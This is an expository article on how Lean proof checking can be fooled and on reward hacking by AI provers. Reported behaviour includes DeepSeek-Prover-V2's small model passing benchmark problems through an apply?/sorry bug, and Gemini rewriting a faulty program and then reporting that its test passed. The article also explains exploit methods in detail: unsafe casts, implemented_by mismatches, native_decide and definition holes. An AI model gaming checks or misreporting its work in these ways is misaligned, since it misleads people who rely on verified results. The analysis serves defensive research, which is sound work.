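1. Hanson started with the integer −4,294,967,296, which is −2^32. Lean has an unsafe conversion that gives a value a new type without changing its contents, and he used it to label this negative integer as a natural number. Ordinary Lean code can't produce such an object, because the natural numbers start at zero.
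2. A metaprogram used the object as the value of a definition called `badNat` and sent the definition to the kernel in the normal way. The kernel accepted it.
3. Hanson then asked the kernel to compare `badNat` with N = 2^63 − 1. The malformed object confused the kernel's built-in arithmetic, and the kernel accepted both that `badNat` is not less than or equal to N and that N is not less than `badNat`.
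4. For any two natural numbers, one of these claims must be false. Hanson used the contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and `#print axioms` listed only the standard axiom `propext`.

Unlike in Limperg's trick, the kernel had already checked these declarations, so rechecking them made no difference. The `.olean` file preserved the malformed number exactly, and lean4checker accepted the proof. So did SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement and also reads `.olean` files.

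Comparator, a tool for the same job from the Lean FRO (the organisation that develops Lean), rejected it. Comparator writes the declarations out as text and then reads the text back in. It wrote `badNat` as 4294967296, with no minus sign. That is the ordinary number 2^32, which is much smaller than N, so the claim that `badNat` is not less than or equal to N became false and its proof failed. The text format had no way to represent the malformed number, so Comparator didn't have to recognise it.

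SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, released a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's message. The tool was always meant to reject unsafe definitions, but it checked for them after replaying the proof. The replay leaves unsafe definitions out, so SafeVerify missed the one in Hanson's file. It now checks before the replay, which blocks Hanson's route, although it still has to load the `.olean` file.

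### Kernel bug or broken assumption

The people who discussed the example disagreed about whether the kernel was at fault. GasStationManager thought it was. He argued that either the kernel's own fast arithmetic should be robust or the arithmetic should be left to the compiler, whose use shows up in the list of axioms. He also pointed out that an author could easily hide the trick inside a tactic, and that someone who used the tactic could not tell from the finished proof that anything was wrong.

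Böving called the natural numbers "a red herring". The kernel relies on every object it receives having been built by Lean's normal constructors, and numbers are only one place where this can fail. His other example was the hash code that each expression carries, a short number calculated from the expression's contents. The kernel uses these codes when it compares expressions but doesn't recalculate them. Böving was almost willing to bet that somebody could build an expression with a forged code that did "something funny". He argued that no kernel can guard every pointer it follows, and he suspected that Rocq's kernel has the same weakness. In his view, everyday Lean is a fast version for well-meaning users, and anyone facing an opponent should use a separate checker.

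Soundness is defined by which terms a kernel may accept, and Hanson's object is not a term of Lean's core language, so the definition doesn't settle the argument. Böving has the better case on how to repair the problem, since a test for negative numbers would have stopped this example but not one with a forged pointer or hash code. GasStationManager's complaint still has some merit, because a few lines of Lean were enough to cause the problem and the kernel could presumably check the sign of a number. Hanson suspected that the developers would not want the kernel to check everything it receives, because the checks would slow it down, but nobody in the discussion measured by how much.

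Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone apart from AI companies should care whether somebody can cheat Lean. He was more worried about his own computer, since reading a proof properly means opening it in an editor, which runs the proof's code. An attacker who compromised one Mathlib reviewer this way could reach many other people. Böving replied that automated competitions need a judge that nobody can trick. TheoremMarketplace, a site that runs such a competition, offers bounties for proofs, and Hanson believed he could have claimed them with his file. Vadim Fomin, who runs the site, said it used only play money because he hadn't been confident it was secure.

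### native_decide and trust in the compiler

Users can also choose to rely on something outside the kernel by using Lean's official tactic `native_decide`. It applies to statements that can be settled by running a procedure that always finishes, such as a test of whether a particular number is prime. The tactic `decide` proves such a statement by running the procedure through Lean's own evaluation rules, which is slow. `native_decide` runs a compiled version of the procedure instead.

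*Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025) describes three options for proofs with heavy computation. `decide` is inefficient, `native_decide` bypasses the kernel, and writing a metaprogram for each proof takes a lot of work.

De Moura came to regret the feature behind `native_decide`. He wrote in a reply to Cheval (2022, *Type theory of lean 4*) that the intended user never used it. He also said that Lean's compiler was a complex new program with many bugs that people could exploit to prove `False`. He feared a disaster in which somebody announced a really important result in Lean that turned out to depend on a compiler bug.

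Carneiro defended the feature for proofs that need huge calculations, as long as users are open about what they are trusting. Buzzard noted that mathematicians already accept proofs with less assurance than this. For example, the proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture relies on custom code for numbers below about 10^30, and he suggested that perhaps only its author had ever looked at the code. Carneiro and de Moura agreed that Mathlib should ban the feature, although Carneiro would have allowed exceptions in a clearly marked folder. Three years later, Rothgang (2025) reported in *Linter for native_decide* that the automated checks still didn't enforce a ban, and proposed a tool to do it.

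### How Lean records native evaluation

Until Lean 4.28, a proof by `native_decide` made the kernel call the compiled code, and the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` turned the result into a proof. The kernel could also call compiled code when a proof didn't use the axiom, which caused a soundness bug.

Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, proved `False` using a program that drew a random byte and returned true for half of the possible values. One theorem stated that the program had returned false, and another that it had returned true. Each had an even chance of compiling, so about one time in four both compiled and contradicted each other. `#print axioms` listed no axioms for the proof.

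Morrison fixed this by making every such request depend on a new axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. The first draft stated `False`, which would have let anyone prove anything. Carneiro remarked that "the robots" had already discovered how effective it was, and Morrison changed the statement to `True`, so that the axiom's only effect was to appear in the list.

In February, Breitner (2026) announced the current design in *Heads up*. It uses a separate axiom for each computation, and Lean (2026) adopted it in version 4.29.0, released on 27 March. The tactic now runs the compiled code itself and adds the axiom if the answer is true, so the kernel no longer calls the compiler. The new axioms have names such as `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, where the first part is the name of the theorem and `bv_decide` is another tactic that uses native evaluation. A reader can click on an axiom's name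 to jump to the tactic that added it.

Because each computation now has its own axiom name, human readers can see exactly which results they are taking on trust. Automated checking is harder, because scripts can no longer just search for a few fixed names. Users of Axiom Math's tool can allow all of a theorem's `native_decide` axioms by giving a pattern that matches their names. The documentation advises against this for untrusted code, because an attacker could write a false axiom with a matching name.

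### When compiled code and definitions disagree

Even a perfect compiler would not make `native_decide` safe. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute tells the compiler to replace one function with another. A library author can use it to give a function a simple definition for proofs and a faster one for running programs. Lean doesn't check that the two agree.

In the discussion of his malformed number, Hanson gave an example that defines a value as true and uses `implemented_by` to make the compiled version false. The kernel can prove that the value is true, `native_decide` can prove that it is false, and the two together prove `False`. Carneiro therefore regards every use of `implemented_by` as effectively an axiom once native evaluation is involved. The `extern` attribute similarly replaces the compiled version of a function with one written in another language, such as C. *ofReduceBool and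 all that* (Carneiro, 2025) points out that people who accept `native_decide` are trusting an unlimited set of compiler extensions, because any library can add more.

These replacements can also be wrong by accident. In *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, cmlsharp (2025) found a mismatch between the definition and the fast version of a function in Lean's own library. The function can add up the part of an array between a start position and a stop position. For the array 1, 2, 3 and a stop position of 5, which is past the end, the definition stopped at the end and gave 6, but the fast version gave 0.

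Böving had a fix ready in about an hour. The next morning GasStationManager reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found that the fixed version crashed when the start position was also past the end. cmlsharp suggested proving in Lean that the two versions agree. The proof would have to assume that every array is small enough for the computer's memory addresses, which is guaranteed in Lean's documentation but can't be proved in Lean.

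Functions for input and output cause a subtler problem. Lean's definitions represent the state of the outside world as a value, and each operation takes the current state and returns the next one. A program can keep an old state and use it again. According to the definitions, repeating an operation from that state must give the same result, but the real world may have changed in the meantime. Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, collected ways to exploit such mismatches, including one by Robin Arnez that twice reads a counter of the work Lean has done. By the definitions the two readings must be equal, but `native_decide` finds that they differ.

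Voss (2025), in *Trusting native_decide*, guessed that formally proving the compiler correct might cost tens of millions of dollars. When he asked how confident Carneiro was that the replacements in Lean's core library were consistent, Carneiro answered that they definitely were not. Rute suggested a cheaper approach, a fast tactic for common calculations that would produce proofs the kernel can check. Carneiro suggested tracking which replacements each computation uses. This is hard to do after compilation, because an `.olean` file contains the compiled result but not how the compiler produced it.

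In July 2025, Cameron Zwarich said he wanted a plan for fixing all the known `native_decide` bugs, starting with those that people were likely to run into when training AI systems on Mathlib by reinforcement learning.

### Trail of Bits and the string slice

More than a year later, Lean's strings still had at least one such mismatch. Lean defines a string in terms of bytes for use in proofs, but running programs use a separate form with its own optimised functions. One of these functions extracts the part of a string between two byte positions.

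Cha (2024), in *the way String.extract handles invalid byte positions*, had already noticed that the function returned the whole string when a position fell in the middle of a character. Sebastian Ullrich replied that the rule was "garbage in, garbage out". That rule is reasonable for a programming language, but in a proof assistant the definition and the compiled code also have to return the same result for invalid positions.

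In September 2026, Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in which the definition and the compiled code did not match. The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to try out a new method of code review. When a program asks for one byte of a string at an extremely large position, the definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returns the entire original string.

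In the company's example, the original string was "a truly marvelous proof", Fermat's description of the argument he never wrote down. Lean's ordinary evaluation proved that the slice was empty, and `native_decide` proved that it contained the whole phrase. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and the theorem follows from this contradiction. The joke was aimed at Anthropic, which had announced a formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

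The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A developer opened a fix for its memory-safety part about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the bug, and the Lean team merged the fix roughly three hours after the report. Fixing the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days, and version 4.34.0-rc1 includes that fix.

`#print axioms` exposed the false proof by listing a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, alongside the three standard ones. A script that allowed only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof, but one that also allowed `native_decide` axioms by name pattern would have accepted it, because this axiom came from the real tactic and had a genuine name.

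## Reward hacking by AI systems that write proofs

An AI system that writes proofs is supposed to prove theorems, but its reward in training usually depends on whether a checking script reports success. If the script accepts a false proof, the system earns the reward without proving the theorem, which is reward hacking. This doesn't require intent, only that training makes the false proofs more common.

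Reward hacking is different from a directed search for bugs. When Stérin set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False`, finding one was the correct result. Such a search shows what a model can find when asked, but it is weak evidence about what a model learns to do unprompted during training.

False successes also come from honest mistakes. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, announced that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had solved one of 297 open conjectures written in Lean. The model had apparently proved the statement Hatfield gave it, but Paul Lezeau replied that the statement was a trivial bound already known in the literature and had been mistakenly tagged as an open problem.

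### How training reinforces a false acceptance

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at each theorem, a script runs Lean on them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the rewarded attempts become more likely. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a typical setup at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each round of training took 256 theorems with 32 attempts at each, and an attempt earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Training of this kind pushes up the probability that the script accepts an attempt, which is a sum of two parts:

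*P(accepted) = P(accepted and valid) + P(accepted and invalid)*

The algorithm sees only the total, so it reinforces any false acceptance exactly as it would a real proof.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the training set includes 10,000 goals that the model has no realistic chance of proving honestly, because they are too hard or false. The model makes 64 attempts at each, or 640,000 in total, and one attempt in 1,000 happens to contain something that causes the script to accept it wrongly. Then about 640 attempts earn a reward, all for false proofs. These are spread over about 620 goals, since the chance that a goal gets at least one is 1 − 0.999^64, or 6.2%.

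An exploit rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but the other 639,360 attempts do little to counteract it. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same theorem. In its standard form, the algorithm gives each attempt a score:

*score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

If all 64 attempts at a goal fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that goal. If exactly one attempt succeeds, its score is √63, or about 7.9, and each failure scores about −0.13. If half the attempts succeed, each success scores only 1. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, and on these 10,000 goals every success is an exploit. If training raises the exploit rate to one attempt in 100, about 4,700 of these goals produce a total of 6,400 false rewards.

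Real training is less lopsided, because the model also earns rewards for honest proofs. Ren and colleagues chose theorems that an earlier version of their model could already solve, which should remove most of those the model had little chance of proving. But "solved" meant accepted by the checker, so a theorem that the earlier version had solved only with an exploit could have stayed in. In a stage called expert iteration, they also used accepted proofs of hard problems as examples for training the next model, which would have learned to imitate any false proof among them.

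Training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. Hanson's exploit with the malformed number took several unusual steps, which a model is unlikely to combine by chance. A model is much more likely to stumble on an exploit that uses a common tactic, as in the best-documented case.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the tactic apply?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues reported that the larger model proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad mathematics, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, drawn from an American undergraduate competition. The PutnamBench score was far above the previous record.

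The paper also reported that the small model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not, which brought the combined total to 62. It did this in the mode where it writes a proof directly, without reasoning in words first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 problems in this mode and the large model solved 16. With reasoning, the small model solved only 11. These results were odd because both the larger size and the written reasoning helped on the paper's other benchmarks.

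Ren and colleagues explained the result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a set to a natural number, and they thought this helped it with problems about finite sizes. They printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

Jiang (2025) started a Lean Zulip thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about the new record. Within a day, Wang Jingting replied that both printed proofs used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, the tactic fills the gap with `sorry`, which spares the user an "unsolved goals" error while they are still working on the proof. Lean is then supposed to warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.

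The two printed proofs were for problem A4 from 2005 and problem B4 from 2007. Pietro Monticone found other errors in them, including a failed rewriting step just before the `apply?` in the second. He also found an `apply?` in one of the 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had released. The theorem to be proved was that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The usual proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and the model had written `apply?` where it needed to prove that inequality.

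Auguste Poiroux had just checked all the miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, and found no problems. He soon realised that Lean 4.9.0 had not warned him about the `sorry`.

### Why nobody saw a warning

People in the thread first suspected DeepSeek's checking pipeline. AI developers usually send proofs to Lean through a REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns Lean's messages. Poiroux knew of recently fixed REPL bugs that had let similar proofs through. But those bugs affected a mode that checks one tactic at a time, and he thought DeepSeek was probably submitting whole files. The server that the rival Kimina project used for its own prover flagged the first printed proof as incomplete, which also seemed to point to DeepSeek's setup.

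Thomas Zhu suggested that the warning might have been lost among other messages, since a failed `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions and the editor VS Code shows at most 500 messages. Poiroux wondered whether the model had learned to use `apply?` to hide errors. But he checked the REPL and found that it returned every message. For the miniF2F proof, these included the `sorry` warning in Lean 4.18.0 but not in Lean 4.9.0.

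Zhu then compiled DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions in a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project without any REPL, and still saw no warning. This showed that the bug was in Lean itself, in the part that processes the file and reports problems to the user. It combined two things:

1. Lean has a special "synthetic" `sorry` for places where it has already reported an error. It stays quiet about later problems connected with such a place, so that one mistake doesn't cause a long string of messages. In older versions, `apply?` inserted a synthetic `sorry` without having reported any error.
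2. `Cardinal.toNat` can leave a universe level in the proof that does not appear in the theorem's statement. In combination with the synthetic `sorry`, this made Lean drop the theorem without an error message.

The theorem never entered the environment, and the kernel never checked it. Lean still finished normally and reported success. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary he posted for DeepSeek's researchers, Rute (2025) concludes that the bug was in Lean's front end, not in the kernel.

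DeepSeek's pipeline was also partly at fault. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that its checking script relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new version probably did the same. If so, the script would have accepted a proof whenever Lean printed no warning. Rute noted that `#print axioms` would have caught all three proofs, but only because it would have reported that the theorems did not exist. lean4checker alone would not have caught them, because Lean had never saved the theorems for it to replay.

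Sources differ on when the bug disappeared. RexWang, a tester in Jiang's thread, could reproduce the silent behaviour only in versions up to 4.12.0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) say in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that it affected versions before 4.20.0. Either way, DeepSeek was using a version almost a year old. Upgrading would have caused other problems. When RexWang ran the released miniF2F proofs in version 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed.

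### The separate bug in #print axioms

While investigating the miniF2F proof, Zhu found a second bug, and people in the thread confused the two for a time. In Lean 4.19.0, `#print axioms` could report that a theorem used no axioms even though its proof was a plain `sorry`. This happened when the proof contained a universe level that the statement didn't. Lean showed an error for the theorem but kept a partial record of the theorem, and `#print axioms` did not detect the `sorry`. Zhu thought the cause was a change that lets Lean process parts of a file in parallel.

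Rute at first thought this showed that an AI system had found a very subtle flaw in Lean and could now defeat `#print axioms`. Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug is a bug in the kernel, whereas this one was in "a convenience command". Rute withdrew the term "soundness bug" and apologised for being too sensationalist. The `#print axioms` bug can't explain DeepSeek's results, because it is absent from Lean 4.18.0 and DeepSeek used the earlier 4.9.0.

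Zhu had argued against Rute that DeepSeek's pipeline was to blame, not Lean. After his test in the fresh project, he retracted much of his argument because the model had exploited a fault in Lean, though not the one Rute had in mind.

### Whether the model learned the trick in training

DeepSeek has not published a record of how the trick spread during training, so the evidence is circumstantial, though fairly strong. Xin had seen no `apply?` in proofs from the previous version, which used the same testing environment. The new small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which supplies the second ingredient of the exploit, even in problems with no obvious need for it. Zhu thought the "skill" in the paper's heading was really skill at exploiting a bug in the proving environment.

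Rute asked why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere if it could close any goal. Leni Aniva guessed that DeepSeek had not trained the model for long enough. A simpler explanation may be that `apply?` alone normally produces a warning, even in Lean 4.9.0, so an attempt that used it earned a reward only if it also had the universe problem. A model would produce that combination much less often than `apply?` alone.

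GasStationManager, the developer of SafeVerify, commented under Rute's summary that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it has found one, because nothing in its reward marks the proof as wrong. He advised laboratories to use the safest available checks during training, even if they slow it down. Checking proofs after training can correct a benchmark score, but the model will still tend to use the exploit.

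### How DeepSeek revised its scores

The bug had little effect on the main reported scores. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench's leaderboard, ran SafeVerify on the large model's 49 proofs and reported on 3 June 2025 that all of them passed. He still lowered the score to 47 out of 657, because errors in two of the formal statements made them much easier than the original problems. The 88.9% score on miniF2F was for the test problems, while the bad proof was for one of the validation problems, which make up the other half of the benchmark.

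The small model's result did not hold up as well. DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to messages from August in Jiang's thread, the new version acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It also describes how the model exploited contradictory assumptions in a problem from another benchmark, which is a fault in the problem statement, not the checking. *Prover Agent* (2025), which compares several provers, uses DeepSeek's revised results for this reason. It also mentions a separate REPL bug that can let invalid proofs through.

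According to the revised paper, the large model's output does not show this behaviour. GasStationManager doubted this claim. DeepSeek had removed the bad miniF2F proof from its release, and one entry in a table of the large model's results had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. He took these changes as evidence that the large model had written the proof.

The original paper suggests another explanation, that the false proof probably came from a combination of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that planned the steps, and a 7-billion-parameter prover that filled them in. The paper's table separates the 220 validation problems solved during the training curriculum from two that the large model added later, both in a different category from the false proof. The 220 make up 90.2% of the validation set, which is the figure that Ren and colleagues give for the combination. If so, the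 large model may not have produced the false proof, but the proof was accepted while DeepSeek was producing training data, which is worse than an error in a final test.

### ProofGate's audit of 635 released proofs

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the proofs that the developers of three well-known AI provers had published, in *ProofGate* (2026). They found 635 proofs to check, all for miniF2F, with 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. They inspected the axioms behind each proof, using the same version of Lean's library as the prover's developers. No proof contained `sorry`, and none used any axioms other than the standard three and those that express trust in the compiler.

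Under a stricter test that allows only the three standard axioms, all 438 DeepSeek proofs still passed, but only 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs did. The other 11 used `native_decide`. These 11 may all be proofs of true statements, and `native_decide` is an official tactic, so calling them reward hacking would be unfair unless Kimina's developers had meant to forbid the tactic. But they rely on the compiler, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks ban the tactic or carefully restrict it.

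The clean result for DeepSeek is consistent with the 2025 finding. The original release had 439 miniF2F solutions, one of them false. DeepSeek later removed that one, leaving the 438 that Yang and colleagues audited. In May 2025, volunteers had already run SafeVerify on the original set and found the same single failure, the `apply?` proof. Another proof needed about 18 GB of memory to check, but it passed on a larger computer.

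The audit also did not cover the small model's PutnamBench proofs, where most of the exploitation took place, because it was limited to miniF2F. Released proofs are generally poor evidence about reward hacking, since developers choose what to release and can remove a bad proof after somebody complains, as DeepSeek did. The attempts that earned rewards during training would be much more informative, but Yang and colleagues had no access to them. They could not check any proofs from the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of proofs.

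### The small DeepSeek model a year later

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show that the exploit was still occurring after discussion of it had ended. In August 2026, they tested a search method on three existing provers, including DeepSeek's small model. Their method builds a tree of proof plans instead of sampling independent proofs, and it spends more attempts on the branches where more proofs compile. After the search, they ran `#print axioms` on every proof their script had accepted and discarded those that depended on `sorryAx`.

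DeepSeek's small model got these results on 659 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 (31%) |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 (44%) |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 (41%) |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 (43%) |

The tree search produced more than twice as many false proofs as plain sampling, but it also produced more real ones. With 128 attempts, the false share is almost the same for both methods, so Vamshi and Yang are right not to blame the search, though the counts are small. Their experiment shows that a model can keep using an exploit in new projects long after its developers have acknowledged the problem, and that a researcher who skipped the audit would have reported 44 solved problems instead of 25. It doesn't show anyone training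 a model to cheat, because Vamshi and Yang kept the model fixed throughout.

Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0 and a later version of the Kimina server than the one that flagged one of DeepSeek's printed proofs as incomplete in 2025, yet the false proofs passed the later server's check. They describe that check as a scan of the source for `sorry`, which would miss a `sorry` that a tactic inserts. They do not explain why the earlier version did better.

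They found no proof from the Kimina or Goedel provers that depended on `sorryAx`. The DeepSeek model sometimes tried the exploit on two physics benchmarks and on miniF2F, but it didn't succeed there. Since two of the three provers in this test showed no sign of the best-known loophole, Ammanamanchi and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", though this is a sensible warning to developers. The Kimina and Goedel provers may never have found the loophole in training, or their developers' checks may have prevented it from being rewarded.

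Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a loophole that doesn't require a bug. Benchmarks often state a problem as a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean adds that theorem to the environment, so a prover with access to it could cite the unproved theorem to prove the same statement. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without making it available for use. They don't report any model exploiting this loophole.

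### De Moura's claim about cheating the kernel

De Moura has said that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat the kernel. He is well placed to know, since companies such as OpenAI report bugs to Lean's developers. The public evidence supports only the weaker claim that a prover has learned to get false proofs past a checking script. In the DeepSeek case, the theorem never reached the kernel, so the kernel made no mistake.

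AI models have helped to find kernel bugs, but there appears to be no published case in which a model found one unprompted during training. Stérin asked his model to look for bugs, and the search found proofs of `False` in Rocq, nanoda and lean4lean. Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to report three faults in Lean, but nobody has publicly described those faults as something that a model exploited for reward.

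Some indirect evidence points towards cheating in training. Zwarich wanted to start with the `native_decide` bugs that matter for reinforcement learning, which suggests that Lean's developers took the problem seriously, but he did not say that a particular model had exploited one.

DeepSeek's small model arguably used a trick in Lean code to cheat on a benchmark in 2025. In February 2026, Adomas Baliuka wrote in Hatfield's thread that he was not aware of any language model that had done this, though he expected it to happen under reinforcement learning. He may have been thinking of more deliberate tricks, such as metaprograms that tamper with Lean's records, and there is no public record of a model using those to cheat on a benchmark.

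People in Jiang's thread disagreed about how likely the more elaborate tricks are. David Xu worried that a model might learn to run system commands and tamper with the checking program. Zhu thought this very unlikely because the training data would not contain examples. Alex Meiburg replied that a large language model has certainly seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system, and that models in other settings have altered tests to pass them. He still didn't think it was worth worrying about until somebody saw a prover call the operating system.

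De Moura may know of cases that the companies have not disclosed. Outsiders discovered the DeepSeek exploit only because the company had published two of the false proofs as examples of a new skill. A company that catches an exploit during training can fix its checker and has no obligation to tell anyone. To test de Moura's claim, outsiders would need the proof attempts from training that Lean's kernel accepted but a stricter checker then rejected. No company appears to have published such a collection.

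## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can be valid and still prove something other than what its reader wanted. The kernel checks the proof against the Lean statement and has no access to the textbook exercise or conjecture it was translated from. If the translation is wrong, even a perfect kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal statement it is supposed to express. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who uses AI tools to formalize solutions to open problems, considers misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. He wrote this in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread started by Rute (2025).

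*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, sorts misformalizations by the source of the error. The translator may have made a mistake, the informal text may have left something unsaid, or the informal text may be wrong. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection, and at least 83% of these errors were translation mistakes.

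### How a statement can go wrong

ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover, has many examples. Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, asked what quality control it had been through, and other Lean users began reading the problems. One problem says that for any real number α, infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q satisfy |α − p/q| < 1/q². The Lean version says that for every positive n there is such a pair. Niels Voss pointed out that the pairs don't have to be different, so the Lean version is true if even one pair exists. The informal problem is also wrong, because if α is −2, p/q is always more than 2 away from it.

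Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Lean can also treat an undeclared name as a new variable that stands for anything. Another ProverBench problem was supposed to state that 4kxy − 1 never divides x^m + y^n. In the Lean version, z was defined as the sum within a hypothesis but was undefined in the conclusion, so Lean treated it there as a new variable. The resulting theorem was that 4kxy − 1 divides no positive integer, which Voss refuted in one line.

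A theorem can also look right and rest on a bad definition. Here is a made-up example. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as with 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. Suppose someone writes:

```
def IsPerfect (n : Nat) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n
theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n
```

The theorem says that an odd perfect number exists, and it reads exactly like the open problem. But the definition of "perfect" mistakenly includes n among the divisors that must add up to n, so 1 counts as perfect, and since 1 is odd the proof is trivial. A reader who checks only the last line, and not the definition, will miss the error.

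A solver may also change the statement it was asked to prove. Asked to prove something for every n, it could return a theorem with the same name and an extra hypothesis, n < 100. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on LessWrong, reports a first-hand case from software testing. An early version of Google's Gemini was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked to write a test for it. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported that it had passed. In Lean, software can catch such a change by automatically comparing the two statements, if someone has kept a trusted copy of the original.

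### Contradictory hypotheses and mathd_algebra_275

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, they imply `False`, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes.

This happened in `mathd_algebra_275`, a school algebra problem from the miniF2F benchmark. The problem is to find r^(6x+2), where r is the fourth root of 11 and r^(3x−3) = 1/5. Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8, the answer is (1/5)² · r^8, or 121/25.

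The Lean version wrote r as `(11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)`. This marks 11 as a real number but leaves the type of 1/4 open, and Sébastien Gouëzel explained in Rute's thread that Lean reads it as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The rest follows quickly:

1. 11^0 is 1, so r has become 1.
2. Any power of 1 is 1, so the hypothesis says 1 = 1/5, which is false.
3. The conclusion now says 1 = 121/25, which is also false, but the theorem only claims that the hypothesis implies it.

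Thomas Zhu found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the theorem with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False`. Kimina's prover had not solved it. Neither team had noticed the mistake, although the AI company Harmonic had already corrected it in its own copy of miniF2F. Zhu proposed a correction to Kimina's copy, and Mert Ünsal of the Kimina team accepted it fifteen minutes later.

`#print axioms` doesn't flag such a case, because hypotheses are part of the statement. It would help detect a related fault in ProverBench, where Alex Meiburg estimated that a third of the problems declare axioms. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3. The Lean version made this an axiom about every linear T, including the zero function, so it implies 0 = 3. Eric Wieser immediately derived `False` from it.

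Bad definitions can also cause contradictions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier version of a problem from CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, in which N was meant to be the smallest period of a pattern. The formal statement therefore included the assumption that no smaller number was a period. Lean could easily refute this assumption, presumably because every pattern repeats after zero steps.

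### Whether this is cheating

Zhu thought that DeepSeek's model had clearly exploited the error in `mathd_algebra_275`, and that it might have learned to recognise faulty statements during training. One example can't settle that, because `exfalso` is an ordinary tactic, and a prover that simplifies the hypotheses first, as many legitimate proofs do, would derive 1 = 1/5 without looking for a contradiction.

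The theorem is true as written and the proof is complete, so "cheating" seems the wrong word for the proof itself. In the `apply?` case, there was no proof. A mathematician given the same Lean statement could reasonably give the same answer, though they would probably also mention that the statement misstated the intended problem. Training that rewards only accepted proofs does not reward mentioning this.

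The proof still shouldn't count as solving the problem, because it doesn't involve the fourth root of 11. It also fits the definition of reward hacking if the intended task was to solve the algebra problem. The damage is more limited than with `apply?`, because a habit of looking for contradictions can inflate a benchmark score but can't produce a proof of a false statement. On a well-posed problem, the habit only wastes some effort.

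### Definition holes

Some problems, such as "what is the smallest n with this property?", require an answer as well as a proof. In Lean, the problem statement can leave the answer as a blank definition for the solver to fill in. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool that rejected Hanson's malformed number, calls this blank a definition hole.

Its main example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers:

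```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The solver is supposed to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and then prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. But `RiemannHypothesis` is also a proposition, so the solver can use it as the answer. The theorem then becomes "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds", which takes one step to prove.

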